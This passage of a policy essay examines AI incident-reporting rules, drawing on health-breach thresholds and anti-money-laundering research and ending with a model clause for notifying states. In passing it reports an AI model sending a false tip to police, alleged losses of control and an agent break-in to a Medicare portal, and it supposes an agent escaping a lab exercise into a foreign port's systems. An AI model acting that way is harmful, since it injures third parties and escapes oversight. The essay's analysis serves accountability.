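| Tell the people affected | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days of discovery |
| Tell HHS | Within 60 days of the end of the year | Within 60 days of discovery |
| Tell the media | No | Yes, if more than 500 live in one state |
| Breaches reported | 74,299 | 663 |
| People affected | 340,618 | About 242.9 million |
| Investigations opened | 2 | 663 |

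The threshold effectively separates urgent reports from the rest. Fewer than 1 percent of the reports covered 99.9 percent of the people affected. Even without the largest breach, which affected about 192 million people, that share would be over 99 percent.

The lower level makes avoidance less rewarding. A hospital that divides a breach of 540 people into 12 breaches of 45 still has to write to every patient and report all 12 to HHS, though the reports may arrive more than a year later. HHS can then see that one organisation has had several similar breaches. It also receives counts from above and below the threshold, which researchers need to detect bunching.

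Dividing a reporting burden into smaller steps can make avoidance unprofitable. The firm in the opening section's decision model could avoid a $50,000 burden at an expected cost of $28,000. If lawmakers divided that burden into five steps of $10,000, avoiding one step would save only $10,000. If the penalty also fell to a fifth, or $80,000, a 5 percent chance of detection would make the expected penalty $4,000. With the $8,000 cost of rearranging, avoidance would cost $12,000, which is more than the firm would save.

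But under the health rule, only the paperwork is graduated, not the consequences. Between 499 and 500 people, the chance of an investigation rises from about one in 37,000 to a certainty, and the breach goes on a public list. An organisation near the threshold still has a strong reason to settle on the lower count.

The remedy is to investigate some of the smaller breaches. In 2016 HHS's civil rights office told its regional staff to do more of this, including where one organisation had filed many reports about similar problems. The office opened two such investigations for 2024, which suggests that little of the effort has lasted. Investigating a random 1 percent of the smaller breaches would add 743 cases and more than double the caseload. Targeting repeat reporters and the 885 small hacking incidents would take fewer resources. Those incidents affected an average of 87 people each, compared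 with fewer than five for small breaches overall.

### Early notices and outside detection

A short first notice with later updates would have reduced the delay in the Medicare case, and the health rule lets organisations notify patients in one or more mailings as they learn more. Staged notice fails if nobody follows up, as with the hospitals that left a placeholder of 500 victims on the public list for years. The law should therefore require corrections and set a date for the next update.

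An early-notice rule also can't shorten the time a company takes to detect an incident. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline of 24 hours from awareness would have saved perhaps a week or two.

Lawmakers can require companies to look for events they would have to report, but someone needs to check that they do. American health organisations must regularly review records of activity on their computer systems. Yet in 2024 HHS investigators found some that reviewed no records and others that reviewed them only after a breach.

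Much of what the public knows about AI incidents currently comes from outsiders and voluntary disclosures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by an AI governance think tank, reports that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents had broken into. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

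Reports from victims and whistleblowers work against all four methods of avoidance. A victim has its own record of what happened, which doesn't depend on how the developer classified the incident. California has made it easy for victims to report, since the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. But a victim may not know that an AI was responsible, a whistleblower may never see the relevant log, and neither helps much with an incident that stays inside the company.

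Audits can reach those incidents, and there is some evidence that they work. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at banks before and after inspections with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks later filed more suspicious transaction reports, especially if the authority took some action after the inspection. Auditors of AI companies would have a harder job, because they would need to reconstruct what an agent did from logs that the company designed.

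### When penalties produce too many reports

Very large fines for failing to report, which a regulator might hope to use instead of these rules, can leave the authorities knowing less. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modelled how this can happen, using banks' reports of suspicious transactions as his example.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect impression of whether the money is dirty. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. A bank that has monitored a transaction therefore reports it whenever

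*chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of reporting*

The chance of laundering is never quite zero, so a large enough fine makes the bank report everything.

In an invented example, 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's impression is right 90 percent of the time. Monitoring costs $1 per transaction and a report costs $50. The government has a 5 percent chance of uncovering laundering that the bank didn't report.

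| Fine for silence | What the bank does | Reports per 100,000 transactions | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $14,200 | Does not monitor | 0 | – |
| $14,200 to $892,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports everything | 100,000 | 1% |

If investigators have time for 1,000 reports, they find about 83 cases of laundering when fines are in the middle range. They find only 10 when fines are highest, the same as if they had picked transactions at random.

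Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful crimes harder, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report. In the example, if the chance of discovery doubles to 10 percent, the bank starts to report everything at a fine of $446,000. He suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record, or a fee for each report.

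His evidence from the United States is suggestive but weak. FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

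The model predicts this, but prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first such fine. Other fines, however, had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have turned to other work after the attacks of September 2001. The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of what investigators learned.

In Italy, however, Gara and colleagues found that the extra reports after inspections were not just the low-quality ones that the crying-wolf theory predicts. The two results are compatible, since an inspection can teach a bank to recognise laundering, while a fine only raises the cost of not reporting. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a later theoretical and empirical study of Italian banks, adds that there can be a trade-off between accurate reporting and deterring launderers. A large number of reports may therefore have some value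 even if most of them are useless.

For serious AI incidents, the danger of overwhelming the recipient with reports seems small at present. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, and one official could read 80 reports in a week. The danger would be greater if near-misses had to be reported, or if the rule covered thousands of businesses that use AI agents. Including the company's estimate of how serious the event is would reduce the danger, because the recipient would learn more than that a report was filed. So would keeping the heaviest penalties for knowing concealment and imposing much lighter ones for reasonable misjudgements.

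### Reform proposals from late 2026

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the requirement is hard to enforce directly. But Michael has threatened to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

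As an incentive, the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company. This addresses a real problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Limiting liability makes reporting less risky without raising the fine for silence, so it should produce fewer defensive reports than a larger fine would. The limit would go too far if it let a company escape responsibility for reckless testing by filing a form. A better rule would protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for the conduct it reports.

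California's proposals would be binding. In November the Governor of California recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent testing matters most for preventing avoidance, because it would let somebody other than the developer see what happens inside the company. Two recently signed laws provide some of what this testing needs, with a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. "Broader" reporting is vague, though. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" and covering losses of control that injure nobody would do more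 to prevent avoidance than lowering the $1 billion limit.

SB 53, as published on the legal website CounselStack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules or guidance that developers could follow instead of the state's, provided they are equivalent or stricter. The federal definition of a control incident is broader than California's because it covers events without outside harm, but narrower because it leaves out incidents that an adversary caused. The office should therefore compare the two category by category before it accepts a substitute.

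In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and want California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also identify how to sort that information as one of the early choices that will shape the system. This is sensible, since the crying-wolf problem depends as much on what the recipient can process as on what companies send. But sorting can't make up for missing reports, so the definition of an incident should come first.

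The most far-reaching proposal is in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo to New York from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. It argues that compute thresholds can't account for AI agents, and that the law should consider how autonomous a system is, where it operates and what tools it can use. It also calls for reports from the whole supply chain, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't see what happens to the copies. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

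Supply-chain reporting would help most with splitting. In the example of the faulty agent at 30 firms, it would give the state 30 records of the losses, which the state could add up without relying on the developer. Replacing compute with autonomy and context is riskier, because companies can dispute words like "autonomous" much more easily than a count of operations. Lawmakers could instead keep a compute threshold and add a test based on autonomy and context, so that a model is covered if it meets either one.

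Matias and Zhang add that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting standards for conflicts of interest. Easier filing would weaken the incentive to avoid reporting, but it would not prevent the lawsuits and bad publicity that may follow a report.

### A model clause for states

An AI incident can also cross a border, and the state where it began may know about it long before the state it harms. According to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. A short clause for such an agreement could combine most of the remedies above. The numbers are illustrative.

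1. A state shall notify every state that an AI emergency has affected or may affect. It shall do so within 24 hours of when its authorities, or the system's developer or operator, knew of the event or would have known with reasonable diligence.
2. An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system's conduct probably contributed to any of the following:
   - death or serious injury of 50 people
   - losses of $500 million
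   - entry into a computer system in another state without permission, whoever or whatever prompted it
   - any other serious danger to people or essential services in another state.
3. States shall count events with a common cause as one. They shall presume a common cause if the same model fails in a similar way within 90 days, unless the evidence shows otherwise.
4. States shall disregard the label that anyone gives an event, and any arrangement that someone made mainly to avoid notice.
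5. The first notice shall give the known facts and an estimate of how serious the event is. The state shall correct and update it at least every three days until the danger has passed. No state shall penalise a mistaken notice made in good faith.
6. Each month, states shall exchange a list of events that reached a tenth of either number in paragraph 2.
7. Each state shall keep a contact point open at all hours and answer another state's questions about a suspected emergency within 48 hours.

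Under the clause, notices go only to states with a stake in the event, which should limit the false alarms each one receives. Its strictest feature is that the state's deadline starts running when a company learns of the incident. A government could break the agreement before any official had heard of the incident, so it would need a domestic law that makes companies report within hours.

### Testing the clause

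Suppose first that a faulty agent corrupts records at 15 banks over seven weeks, five in each of three countries, at a cost of $40 million per bank. The total is $600 million, but each country loses only $200 million. Paragraph 3 makes the failures one event, and the three governments can discover this from the monthly lists, though some weeks late, because each country's losses are well above the $50 million needed for the list. If the 15 banks were in 15 different countries, each $40 million loss would fall below even this lower threshold and stay off the lists, and the governments might never add them up.

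In the second test, an agent escapes from an exercise at a government laboratory and enters the computers of a foreign port. It does no damage. The laboratory records the episode as a software flaw that an unknown hacker exploited through prompt injection. Under the American guidance, that description could keep the episode from counting as a control incident. The description makes no difference under the clause, because the agent entered a foreign system without permission. The laboratory could still claim that human hackers, not an AI, did everything. The port's government could ask questions under paragraph 7, but it couldn't disprove the laboratory's answers without its logs.

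The Medicare break-in can serve as the third. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, so the United States would have had to notify Australia by about August 13, four weeks before the company's email. The diligence test might have required even earlier notice, depending on how quickly a careful company would have searched its test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The notice would have been brief, with a low estimate of the intrusion's seriousness, which seems proportionate for a statistics portal. Australia would have received no notice if OpenAI had not searched its test runs, or if the American government had decided to keep the matter quiet.

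A government can therefore still hide an emergency. It is least likely to admit to incidents involving its own military or intelligence agencies, and these may include some of the most dangerous incidents. Under the Vienna Document, Russia refused to explain its troop movements and later turned inspectors away, and a state could treat questions about AI the same way.

Inspectors with access to tamper-resistant logs could catch many false labels and late notices. But the same logs could reveal how a country's best models work and which foreign systems they can attack, so few governments would open them to a rival. Penalties are easier to agree on if they are modest. States could, for example, stop sending their monthly lists to a government that had concealed an emergency. This would deter only governments that value the lists, and other states would first have to discover the concealment.
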